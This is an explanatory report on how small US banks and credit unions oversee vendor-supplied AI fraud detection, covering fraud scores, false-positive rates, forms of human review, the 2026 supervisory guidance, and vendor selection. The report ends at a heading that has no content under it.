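# Human oversight of AI fraud detection in small banks and credit unions

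## How fraud detection works in a small bank

A fraud detection system is software that examines payments, logins and account applications and flags the ones that look fraudulent. The largest banks tend to build their own, as Hintze reports in *Neck and neck* (2026), an article for the American Bankers Association's journal. Small banks mostly buy theirs from independent vendors such as Nasdaq Verafin, Abrigo or Nice Actimize, or from their core processor, the company that runs a bank's main account and payment software (such as FIS, Jack Henry or Fiserv). The bank's staff then act on what the system flags. They answer to customers and supervisors for the outcome, although they did not build the model and usually cannot see how it works.

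A small bank, for this purpose, is a community bank or credit union with few or no specialists in such models. Official size limits differ. CSBS (2025), the association of US state bank supervisors, surveyed 268 banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and about 69% of them held between $100 million and $1 billion. These banks named card fraud as both their commonest fraud and their costliest, followed by check fraud and then by identity theft and account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of a customer's account. Together the three made up nearly 88% of cases. (The banks chose whether to answer, so the figures describe the respondents better than they describe the industry.)

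### The path of one payment

The bank and figures in this example are invented. The bank handles 200,000 electronic payments a month, 20 of which are fraudulent. One Tuesday evening, a customer uses the bank's phone app to send $1,900 to someone she has never paid before.

The banking app usually belongs to the core processor or to an online-banking company that the bank has hired. Along with the amount and payee, the app automatically sends which phone the customer is using, where it connected, and whether the password has changed recently. The core processor's records supply the customer's balance and past payments. The fraud detection software applies fixed rules to this information, such as a daily limit on transfers, and stops any payment that breaks a firm rule.

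Otherwise the vendor's model uses the data to calculate a fraud score, which ranks payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent. A payment with a score of 900 out of 999 ranks above one with a score of 850, but the score does not mean a 90% chance of fraud unless the vendor has calibrated the scale that way. The software raises an alert or acts when the score is above a set threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold by testing.

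A payment that scores below the threshold goes through without anyone at the bank looking at it. If it scores above the threshold, the system flags it and responds according to settings that the bank and the vendor have agreed on. A hold delays the payment, a block stops the customer's card or a whole type of payment, and a freeze shuts the customer out of the account. The system may also let the payment through and send an alert, a flag that goes to a person for review.

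Suppose the new payee pushes her score over the threshold, and the system holds the $1,900 and raises an alert. The reviewer, a member of the bank's staff, sees the score, perhaps with a reason code (a short label such as "new payee"), checks the account's history and phones the customer, who explains that she is paying a roofer. The reviewer releases the money and records the alert as a false positive, a legitimate payment that the system flagged. In many arrangements, the bank sends that verdict to the vendor, who uses it to train the next version of the model, so a careless verdict can also make that version less accurate.

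In this chain, the bank handles only the review and some of the settings. The vendor runs the model, and the core processor supplies the data and sends the payment.

A bank has about a second to check an instant payment and place any hold, because it can rarely get the money back afterwards. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, describe a Mastercard service that scores a payment before the funds move and sends the result to the paying bank, which can pause or block it. They argue that the delay matters more than a small gain in accuracy because it gives a person time to intervene. Their evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, fell by 20% in 2024 after banks had invested in real-time detection and intervention. Losses fell by only 2%, and the figures do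 not separate the effect of delay from that of better models.

### Rules, labels, anomalies and pooled data

Fixed rules are the oldest method and the easiest to explain. Jonesburg State Bank, in rural Missouri, had capped transfers at $500 on Zelle, a US service for instant payments between people. Fraudsters texted thousands of people in its market a link to a fake login page and used the passwords they collected to send money out. The bank lost $7,000 before it identified the fraud, its president told Hintze. The cap limited the loss by forcing the thieves to make at least fourteen transfers, but it did not detect the fraud. A fraudster who knows about such a cap can still send $499, and a customer who owes a plumber $800 has to find another way to pay.

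To train a model on labelled fraud, the vendor gathers past payments, each labelled according to whether it turned out to be fraudulent. A training program then adjusts the model until the high scores fall mostly on the fraudulent payments. The model learns from past cases that a new payee, a new phone and a password reset an hour earlier are a suspicious combination, so nobody has to write a rule for it. The model also learns any errors in the labels. A fraud that no customer reported counts as an honest payment, and the data contains no examples of a trick that criminals invented last month.

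Anomaly detection does not need labeled data. The software profiles the usual behavior of a customer, or of similar customers, and scores how far a payment departs from it. People can also spot anomalies themselves. Hintze retells a consultant's story of an email forged to look as if it came from a bank's chief executive. It got past nearly every control until the chief financial officer noticed that it had arrived at an odd time of day and stopped the payment. Anomaly detection can also flag legitimate payments, because honest customers often do unusual things, such as buying a car or paying for a parent's funeral. At Wintrust, a Midwestern bank with 170 locations, staff therefore begin by asking the customer whether there is an acceptable reason for the unusual activity.

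Anchin (2026), in *How Community Banks Can Fight AI-Driven Fraud*, a column for the community banks' trade association, claims that AI systems spot anomalies that rules miss and that they learn from each fraud attempt, but he offers no figures. Whether a system learns from each attempt also depends on the product, because many vendors retrain their models at intervals and the models don't change between updates. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, states that payment firms and banks of various sizes widely use machine learning against payment fraud. It also notes that authorities have seen fewer false positives and fewer missed cases, but doesn't say how far this holds for small institutions.

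Every small bank has too few fraud cases to train a model well, and pooling data with other banks helps. The invented bank sees only 240 frauds a year, spread over cards, transfers and stolen logins. A vendor with hundreds of client banks can train one model on all their payments, so a scheme that hit a bank in Ohio in March can raise the fraud scores of similar payments in Oregon in May. The drawback is that the average customer in the pool may not resemble a farm town's customers, who make a few very large payments at harvest.

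Pooling also means that many banks share the same blind spots. Jagtiani and colleagues warn of a similar problem within a single bank, where transaction scoring, voice authentication and anomaly detection will miss the same new fraud if they all learn from the same history. Their example is Zillow, the US property company, which lost $881 million in 2021 after several linked models had all relied on the same rising house prices. House-flipping is very different from payments, so the example is only an analogy and doesn't show how often fraud models fail together. Most commercial products combine several of these methods and add rules, which is one reason a bank should ask its vendor what kind of detection produced a given flag.

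### Why small banks buy, and what they lack

Scarce data is only part of the reason. Community banks told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that they have tight budgets and struggle to attract and keep people with the skills for technology projects. Fraud is also growing. Cornerstone Advisors (2026), a consultancy that is paid partly to help banks select such systems, surveyed 416 executives at banks and credit unions with between $250 million and $50 billion in assets. Roughly 40% of the banks and 50% of the credit unions had higher fraud losses in 2025 than in 2024, and three-quarters of institutions were raising their budgets for prevention.

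Good figures on how many small banks already use AI against fraud are hard to find. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53% of respondents were piloting AI or using it in a limited way in specific functions, but that includes every kind of AI, even chat assistants. BriefGlance's *The AI Imperative* (2026) reports that 39% of institutions with under $1 billion in assets use AI for fraud detection, compared with 74% of those above $250 billion. These figures are second-hand, from a write-up of a public relations agency's report on data from the trade body ProSight. Expectations are higher than current use, and when American Banker asked where AI would matter, fraud detection was the top choice of 66% of community bankers and 43% of credit unions. Some banks may also underreport their use of AI because their core processor built a model into its card service and they never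 bought anything labeled AI.

Buying makes a bank dependent on its vendor, and the OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) gives the best account of this weakness. According to one survey it cites, the three largest core processors served more than 70% of US deposit-taking institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%. American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked* puts the top three's share of credit unions at around half. Community banks complained to the OCC that core providers limit their use of unaffiliated vendors, bundle products, make leaving expensive, and use non-disclosure agreements that keep banks from comparing terms. They also complained of restrictions and fees on access to their own data. This last complaint is perhaps the most serious for oversight, because a bank that must pay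 to extract its own payment history will be slow to check a vendor's claims against it.

The OCC drew these complaints from 22 comment letters and some informal conversations, so they are weak evidence of how common the problems are. Several banks praised particular core processors for open connections to other vendors' software and for up-to-date data formats.

Bankers in the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) also warned that avoiding AI makes a bank more dependent on vendors and leads to a loss of in-house expertise. That may well be true for a bank that would otherwise build its own tools or train its staff, but a bank that only adopts a vendor's model remains as dependent as before. Executives interviewed for *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) wanted regulatory standards to account for the added risk.

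### A neighbouring duty: money laundering

Fraud detection often shares software, and sometimes staff, with money-laundering monitoring. The *2026 Banking Outlook* from BAI, a trade organisation, urges small banks and credit unions to combine the two teams under the name "FRAML". This makes sense because fraud and money laundering overlap in mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money, although the two teams have different duties.

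Fraud detection protects the customer and the bank from losses and works best in the seconds before the money leaves, whereas money-laundering monitoring serves the state. US law requires a bank to look for suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury, normally within 30 days of detection, and forbids it to tell the customer about the report. The customer may be the suspect, and she may have authorised every payment herself. A reviewer who handles such an alert like the roofer's payment, by calling the customer to explain why the system flagged it, could disclose something the bank must legally keep secret. The bank must also report some frauds, so closing the fraud alert does not always finish the matter. This work is a heavy load for a small institution. Money-laundering rules accounted for 25% of compliance costs on average in the 2025 CSBS survey.

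### Why most flags are wrong

The invented bank's system raises 400 alerts a month, and 15 of them turn out to be fraud. Every flag goes to a reviewer, so "flag" and "alert" mean the same thing here.

| Payments in a month | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 385 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 199,595 | 199,600 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |

The detection rate is the share of all fraudulent payments that the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud, here 15 of 400, or 3.75%. The other 385 alerts concern honest customers. Newcomers tend to misread both figures, taking the low precision as a sign that the software is broken and the detection rate as the share of alerts that are real.

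The reason is the base rate, the share of fraud among all payments, which here is one in 10,000. The system wrongly flags only 0.19% of honest payments, about one in 520. But there are 199,980 honest payments, and a tiny share of a huge number swamps most of a very small one. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of honest payments that the system wrongly flags,

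precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If fraud rose to one payment in 100 and the system stayed the same, it would catch 1,500 of 2,000 frauds and wrongly flag about 381 honest payments, raising precision to about 80%. A vendor's precision figure from another bank, or from a test file with a high share of fraud, is therefore a poor guide to the precision a small bank will see. At the original fraud rate, for half the alerts to be real with the same 15 frauds caught, the system could wrongly flag only one honest payment in about 13,000.

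The system is still useful. If the reviewers picked 400 payments at random each month, they would expect to find about one fraud every two years. With the system's flags, they can find up to 15 a month. But reviewing the flags takes staff time and uses up customers' goodwill. Jagtiani and colleagues assume 15 minutes of handling per alert for a hypothetical regional bank with 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false positives. At 15 minutes per alert, the invented small bank would spend 100 hours a month on review, 96 of them on honest customers.

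Overall accuracy, the share of all payments that a system classifies correctly, is nearly worthless here because a system that never flagged anything would score 99.99%, while the useful one scores 99.8%. The detection rate has a subtler flaw: its denominator includes only the frauds the bank knows about. If two victims never noticed their losses, the true figure is 15 of 22, and the vendor's reports will not show this.

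### Forms of human oversight

Anchin advises community banks to "keep humans in the loop". Almost everyone in the field agrees, but the phrase covers very different arrangements.

In the strictest form of oversight, the system only recommends a decision, and nothing happens to the payment until a reviewer acts. No bank can do this for every payment. At one minute each, 200,000 payments would occupy about twenty full-time staff. The invented bank can do it for its 400 alerts if the system holds those payments until someone reviews them. The system releases the other 199,600 without human review, including the five frauds it missed. These releases are automated decisions too, although people seldom describe them that way.

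In a looser arrangement, the system holds, blocks and releases payments by itself, and staff step in only on exceptions, such as a large sum, an angry phone call or a sudden run of blocks on one type of payment. This costs much less than having staff approve every decision, but it works only if the exceptions reach someone.

A person can also set limits in advance and be able to switch the system off, without reviewing individual cases. Jonesburg's $500 cap was one such limit. Jagtiani and colleagues propose another for a bank testing an AI tool on its alerts. If the tool has not outperformed the old process within four weeks, it automatically switches to read-only mode and staff go back to working by hand. A small bank needs to plan how it would switch the system off, since the vendor or core processor may control the switch. A bank that turns off its fraud model on a Friday night also has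 to decide whether payments will stop or go out unchecked.

Most banks mix these forms, sometimes within a single process. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that uses an AI agent, software that carries out several steps of a task by itself, to propose new fraud rules. The bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect, but the rule then stops individual payments without anyone's approval.

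The same report lists misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the belief that having a human involved makes it effective. At the invented bank, for example, a reviewer could close all 400 alerts without reading them. The reviewer would be right about 385 of them, a little over 96%, but would release every fraud the system had caught.

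## What bank supervisors expect of a small bank

US law does not prescribe how a small bank must oversee a fraud model it has bought. Bank examiners rely on general laws against unsafe banking, on anti-money-laundering and consumer protection law, and on guidance, which is not legally binding. Regulators rewrote much of the guidance in 2026 and made most of it less demanding.

A bank's charter determines who examines it. The OCC supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking agency and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises federal credit unions and insures most state-chartered ones.

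### The model-risk guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model's output. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering monitoring. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks' service providers had also relied heavily on the old guidance. Vendors' documents may therefore follow its headings for some time.

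The joint text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as Jonesburg State Bank's $500 cap on transfers. Software that produces a fraud score is a model, whether it learned from labelled fraud or looks for anomalies.

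The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Every bank in the CSBS survey had less than $10 billion. The guidance may still cover a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The agencies don't specify how many models would make that exposure significant. If the invented bank has $600 million in assets and one purchased fraud system, it almost certainly falls outside the guidance. A bank of the same size that issues prepaid cards for a dozen financial apps across the country might be covered.

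The agencies describe this limit differently. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance "generally does not apply" to models at banks of $30 billion or less without significant exposure. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it applies to all community banks, subject to the limitations in the text. Both agencies describe the same document, and the practical difference is probably small.

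The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so no bank of any size has to follow it. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for non-compliance, though the FDIC's summary says non-compliance "alone". A footnote in the joint text explains that examiners can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

Suppose the invented bank never checks its vendor's model, and an update stops the model from flagging account takeovers. An examiner can fault the bank for an unsafe practice if losses mount while nobody is watching, or for breaking the law if suspicious transactions go unreported, but not for ignoring the guidance. She may now have less room to fault the bank at all. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the two agencies directed their examiners in August 2026 to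 focus on material financial risks, which may not include a few thousand dollars of missed fraud.

### Checking a model that the bank did not build

The guidance is still a useful description of good practice, and its passage on vendors fits a small bank well. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they consider the principles applicable anyway. They recommend validating the product, which means finding out whether the model performs as expected and where it fails. The bank's own staff or an outside party can do this by examining the model's design and the reasons for it, the data the vendor used to develop it, and its performance. The bank then keeps comparing the model's output with actual outcomes.

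That comparison is the easiest part for the invented bank. The bank needs the month's 400 alerts, the 15 frauds among them and the five missed frauds that customers reported later, all of which should be in its own files. It doesn't need to see the vendor's code. Judging the design and the training data is much harder because only the vendor has the evidence.

If the invented bank has the vendor adjust the model to exempt farm accounts at harvest, good practice is to record the change, justify it and check its effect. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank may not want to wait during a fraud wave. In such cases, the agencies suggest limiting what the model may do, or watching it more closely, until validation is complete.

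The hardest recommendation for a small bank to meet is "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. A fraud officer who chose the vendor, sets the threshold and reviews the alerts is not independent. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than how the bank is organised, so a bank does not need a separate validation department. An outside specialist could do the review. A manager who had no part in the purchase would be cheaper but may lack the expertise.

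How much of this is worth doing depends on the model's materiality, which reflects the model's purpose and the size of the business it affects. For an immaterial model, a bank may simply list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A model that scores every payment leaving the bank is hard to call immaterial.

In Bulletin 2025-26, issued in October 2025, the OCC said it does not require community banks to validate their models every year. Its examiners will not criticise a bank solely for how often it validates, provided the approach suits the bank's risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. The bulletin interpreted the 2011 guidance, which the agencies have since withdrawn, but in April the OCC cited the bulletin as an earlier step in the same direction. A fixed yearly date also suits fraud models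 badly, because a vendor's update in March can make January's validation obsolete.

### Generative AI and agents

The April guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content, because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance may therefore cover one part of a product but not another. If the invented bank's vendor adds a language model that reads each alert and drafts the reviewer's notes, the guidance covers the fraud score but not the drafting tool.

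Commentators disagree about what the gap in official guidance means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out the problems of AI agents for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that a fixed framework could not keep pace with the technology and that existing duties apply in the meantime. These positions are compatible, because a bank can be fully answerable for an agent while having very little official advice on how to control it.

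In April, the agencies also promised a request for information (a public call for comments) on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is not clear whether they have issued it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request for comments on how the agency should change its examinations of banks' information technology.

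The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI, including AI for fraud detection. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which a recent executive order applies to everything the government previously called AI. The OCC (2026) notes that the April principles still apply to ordinary models and that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. A plain fraud score therefore still falls mainly under the April principles.

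Under the OCC's supervisory framework for AI, a system's risk depends on what it can do and what happens if it goes wrong, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists seven factors that examiners may consider: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well its output can be explained, and where the system came from. The framework bases four illustrative risk tiers on these factors.

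The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may attract closer attention. An agent that released the roofer's $1,900 by itself would be an example, while one that only drafted a note about the payment would probably attract less attention.

Under the framework, a human reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action. The reviewer who closes 400 alerts unread would not meet that description, and the OCC recognises that a large volume of approvals can undermine human review. A bank generally remains accountable for a system it outsources, even if the vendor built it on AI from another company with which the bank has no contract.

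Under the OCC's framework for reviewing AI, examiners should scale their work to a community bank's size, complexity and risk, and to the consequences of each use of AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Departing from it is not enough by itself to justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice to correct a deficiency, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). Law firms still advise their clients to study the framework. They have a financial interest in giving that advice, but examiners do tend to draw their questions from their handbooks.

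Unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve have asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the bank could shut an agent down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, carried by the Khaleej Times, 2026). The sources do not say whether any of those banks were small.

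On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) published a framework for state examiners that includes opening questions, a list of documents to request, and a worksheet for ranking each use of AI by risk. It creates no new legal duties, and each state decides how much of it to adopt, according to the National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. Individual states may set stricter expectations. Michigan's regulator expects the firms it supervises to keep a written program for their AI systems, and Connecticut's regulator plans to review how institutions govern theirs, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A state bank with $600 million in assets could therefore face more detailed questions about AI from state examiners than from federal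 ones.

### Vendors and the credit union gap

In June 2023, the three federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on third parties, the outside companies that a bank relies on. This is the supervisory advice that bears most directly on purchased software. It covers each stage of the relationship, from planning and vetting the vendor to the contract, monitoring and exit. The bank remains responsible for work it outsources and should take more care over vendors that support critical activities. A 2024 guide for community banks adds questions and examples for each stage. Neither document has the force of law.

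The 2023 guidance also covers vendors that refuse to answer a bank's questions. The bank should record what it could not find out, consider the risk and look for another way to limit it. If the vendor will not describe its training data, the invented bank could note the refusal, test the system on its own past payments and let it block fewer payments automatically. Federal rules on the security of customer information make one part of vendor oversight compulsory. A bank must take care in choosing vendors that handle such data and must require them by contract to protect it.

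The banking agencies can also examine many vendors' services under the Bank Service Company Act, but the NCUA has no such power. Congress gave it a similar power when regulators feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, then let that power lapse at the end of 2001. An NCUA examiner can ask a credit union for its vendor's documents but cannot compel the vendor to produce them. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again urged Congress to restore the power and recommended that the NCUA broaden its guidance on models.

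The NCUA did not take part in the April 2026 guidance, although it had joined the other agencies in an earlier call for comments on AI, which the CFPB announced in *Agencies seek wide range of views*. The NCUA's main advice on vendors is a 2007 letter in which it asked credit unions to assess the risks before signing, investigate the vendor, and measure and monitor the arrangement afterwards. These steps are sensible, but the letter predates most of the software this report covers. Credit unions benefit indirectly when their vendor also serves banks, because the banking agencies may examine the same company, but a vendor that serves only credit unions is not subject to that check.

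### Voluntary tools

Small institutions can use several voluntary documents. The US Treasury has backed two for the financial sector: an AI lexicon and a risk-management framework from the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body. The lexicon gives banks, vendors and examiners common definitions, which helps when a vendor and an examiner mean different things by "explainable". CSBS drew on both for its state framework, so a bank that describes its fraud system in their terms may find an examination easier.

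The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation report contains 12 draft practices. They are not legally binding, and national authorities decide whether and how to use them. The report is written for financial institutions of every kind, so a small bank will get more from its warnings about weak human review than from working through all 12 practices.

### The European Union's exception for fraud detection

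The EU has a binding law on AI, but its most demanding requirements mostly do not apply to fraud detection. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. One entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A model that scores payments for fraud is therefore not high-risk under that entry, whatever the size of the bank.

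The exception depends on what the bank does with the output. If a lender used a fraud score on a loan application as evidence that the applicant would not repay, it would be assessing creditworthiness, and the exception would be much harder to claim. EU data-protection law applies separately to automated decisions about people. Still, for an ordinary payment alert, neither Annex III nor the US guidance requires a bank to have a person review each flag.

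### Relief for the bank, or for the vendor?

Supporters of the lighter US approach can point to the burden the old one placed on small banks. The 2011 guidance set no asset limit, and a bank without a single model specialist had to guess how much of it an examiner would demand. The invented bank already spends 100 hours a month reviewing alerts, and the same few people would have to write the validation reports. A bank that avoids a useful fraud model out of too much caution also leaves its customers exposed. The American Banker article on regulatory silence credits the new guidance with recognising this risk.

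The opposing concern is that the guidance weakens small banks' bargaining power with vendors. A small bank asking its vendor for test results could once add that its examiner would want to see them. The vendor can now reply that the guidance has little relevance to a bank of that size and that examiners won't criticize the bank for ignoring it. Three core processors dominate the market, so the bank may have few other arguments. Community banks have complained to the OCC about these companies, but the complaints don't show whether vendors have disclosed less since April.

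The damage is likely to vary by vendor. A vendor that also sells to banks above $30 billion still has to satisfy their validation teams, and can give the same documents to a small client at little cost. If a vendor sells only to small banks, it has lost an outside reason to prepare those documents, and its clients are the least able to demand them. Those clients can still cite the 2023 guidance on third parties, though it is also advisory.

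Some politicians object to the wider loosening of supervision. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). She was mainly concerned about cyber risk, but the same policies affect how firmly an examiner can respond when a bank neglects its fraud model.

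Small banks seem to benefit from dropping the annual validation, because comparing alerts with known fraud each month costs less and will often reveal problems sooner. They can get this benefit without asking the vendor for less evidence. A bank that stops requesting evidence because the guidance is lighter gives up information it cannot produce itself, and it remains responsible for fraud losses.

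| Law or document | Whom it concerns | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against unsafe or unsound practices | US banks and credit unions | Binding |
| Duty to report suspicious transactions | US banks and credit unions | Binding |
| Consumer-protection law, including customers' rights over disputed payments | US banks and credit unions | Binding |
| Security rules for customer information, including data held by vendors | US banks and credit unions | Binding |
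| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Binding, but Annex III excepts fraud detection from its credit-scoring entry |
| Model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Advice |
| OCC Bulletin 2025-26 | Community banks under the OCC | Clarification: no annual validation required |
| Third-party guidance (2023) and community bank guide (2024) | Banks under the three federal banking agencies | Advice |
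| OCC framework for AI, November 2026 | OCC examiners | Advice to examiners |
| CSBS framework for AI, September 2026 | State examiners | Advice; each state decides what to adopt |
| Michigan and Connecticut guidance on AI | Institutions regulated by those states | Statement of what the state regulator expects |
| NCUA letter on vendors (2007) | Credit unions | Advice |
| Treasury-backed lexicon and risk framework | Any financial institution | Voluntary |
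| Financial Stability Board's draft practices | Authorities and financial institutions internationally | Voluntary |

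## Choosing a vendor and writing the contract

A small bank has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, and it may not get another chance to negotiate for years. Core processors offer terms of up to seven years, with better prices for longer terms, according to lawyer Beau Hurtig's Mondaq article *Legal Tips for Dealing With Your Core Processing Vendor*. Suppose the contract for the invented bank's fraud system has two years left, and the bank is deciding whether to renew it or buy something else.

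### Start with the losses

The bank first writes down which losses it wants to reduce. Last year its system missed 60 frauds, or five a month, which cost $120,000. Twelve were account takeovers, averaging $7,000 each. The other 48, mostly on stolen cards, averaged $750. Takeovers made up 70% of the loss, so a product that is mainly good at catching card fraud would leave most of it in place.

The same figures limit what a new system is worth. Stopping half of the missed takeovers would save $42,000 a year. If the new product costs $60,000 a year more than the old one, it must save another $18,000 to break even, most likely by reducing the 96 hours a month that staff spend on honest customers.

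Sometimes a bank doesn't need new software. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), a joint guide for community banks, describes a hypothetical bank with a surge in fraud, whose managers look for the root cause before they compare building new controls with hiring a company. If that bank's account takeovers begin with call-centre staff who reset the password of anyone who knows a customer's birthday, stricter phone checks may prevent more losses than a better model.

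Next, the bank lists what its core processor and online-banking company already provide. Rivner (2026), who heads a company that sells automated alert handling, suggests asking which controls exist, which are switched on and which cost extra. A bank may find that it has been paying for warnings about changed phone numbers but never switched them on. He also recommends asking whether the fraud model receives the signals that the online-banking company collects, which may include evidence that someone is controlling the customer's phone remotely.

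### Core processor, specialist or shared service

The core processor's fraud module is usually the simplest to install because the payment data are already there. The bank also has only one contract to manage and one company to call for support. However, the module makes the bank more dependent on a company it would struggle to replace. If the bank later changes its core processor, it also loses its fraud system, while its staff are still learning new account software.

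The Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* cites a 2022 survey in which 46% of banks that used one of the three largest core processors were dissatisfied with it, compared with 27% of those that used a smaller one. About 40% of banks with under $500 million in assets were dissatisfied or neutral, compared with nearly 80% of those above $5 billion. The survey covered core services in general, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the processors' fraud modules.

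A specialist vendor may have better data on phones and logins, and the bank can keep using that vendor after changing its core processor. But the specialist's software has to connect to the core, and banks in the same survey ranked fees for connecting outside vendors among their worst contract terms. How hard it is to connect depends on the core processor. Jack Henry, for example, offers connections to more than 200 vendors.

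A bank may also get a specialist's product through a third company. Tru Cooperative Bank, a Canadian institution formerly called First West Credit Union, chose the fraud vendor DataVisor and receives its software through VeriPark's digital banking platform, according to a press release reported by The Paypers. The press release includes no results. A bank with this arrangement should know which of the two companies to contact if the alerts stop on a weekend.

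Credit unions can also share a service, often through a company that several of them own. An institution with 400 alerts a month has about 100 hours of review work, too little to employ someone for evenings and weekends. Five such institutions have 500 hours, enough for three full-time reviewers who can cover more of the week. The members have to agree on thresholds and on whose alerts come first when criminals attack all five on the same day. The shared company still has to buy a model from a vendor, so it needs the same evidence as a single bank would.

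The invented bank should look at the core module first because it is cheap to try. If the module can't use data about phones and password changes, it will probably miss the account takeovers that cause most of the loss, and connecting a specialist vendor's system becomes worth the trouble.

### Requirements before demonstrations

The bank should write its requirements before any vendor gives a demonstration. Salespeople show frauds that their product catches, and a manager who has seen the demonstration may start to want whatever the product does well.

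Each requirement needs to be something the bank can check. The invented bank might ask for a system that scores an instant payment within one second, flags at least half of the takeovers it now misses, raises no more than 400 alerts a month and records every action. "Real-time AI protection" would be useless as a requirement because every vendor would claim to meet it. The bank can then ask each vendor to demonstrate the same case from its own files, such as a password reset at 9 p.m. followed by three transfers from a new phone. (A test on the bank's past payments will settle more than any demonstration.)

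### What the vendor's documents prove

Vendors often answer a request for evidence with many documents. The joint guide for community banks lists security audits, independent assessments and industry certifications as useful evidence about a vendor's risk management and internal controls, but none of these has to include a test of whether a model finds fraud.

| Document | What it proves | What it leaves open |
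|---|---|---|
| Security audit report, often a "SOC 2" report | An outside accountant examined the vendor's controls over data and systems. A "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. | Whether the model detects fraud; whether the audit covered this product and the vendor's subcontractors |
| Model description | The vendor can state the model's purpose, its method and the data it uses | Whether the model works; whether the description fits the current version |
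| Validation summary | Someone tested the model and wrote down results | Who did the test and who paid; whether the test payments resemble the bank's; which weaknesses the summary omits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body found that the vendor manages its AI work according to an international standard, with policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments | How accurate any model is; whether the certificate's scope includes the fraud product |
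| Performance figures | The vendor measured something on some set of payments | The share of fraud in that set, the size of the banks, the period, and what the vendor counted as a success |

The security audit matters because the vendor will hold every customer's payment history, but it doesn't show whether the model flags fraud effectively. The bank should also check that the description, validation and performance figures all cover the same version of the model, since a good test result from 2024 is weak evidence for a model the vendor has since retrained.

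Performance figures need the most care because "fraud caught" has several meanings. Suppose a thief takes over an account and sends six payments of $500. The system flags the fifth, and the bank stops that payment and the sixth. The vendor caught 100% of the fraud if you count accounts, one in six if you count flagged payments, and a third if you count money saved ($1,000 of $3,000). All three figures are accurate, but the vendor's brochure will probably use the first.

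### Twelve questions for the vendor

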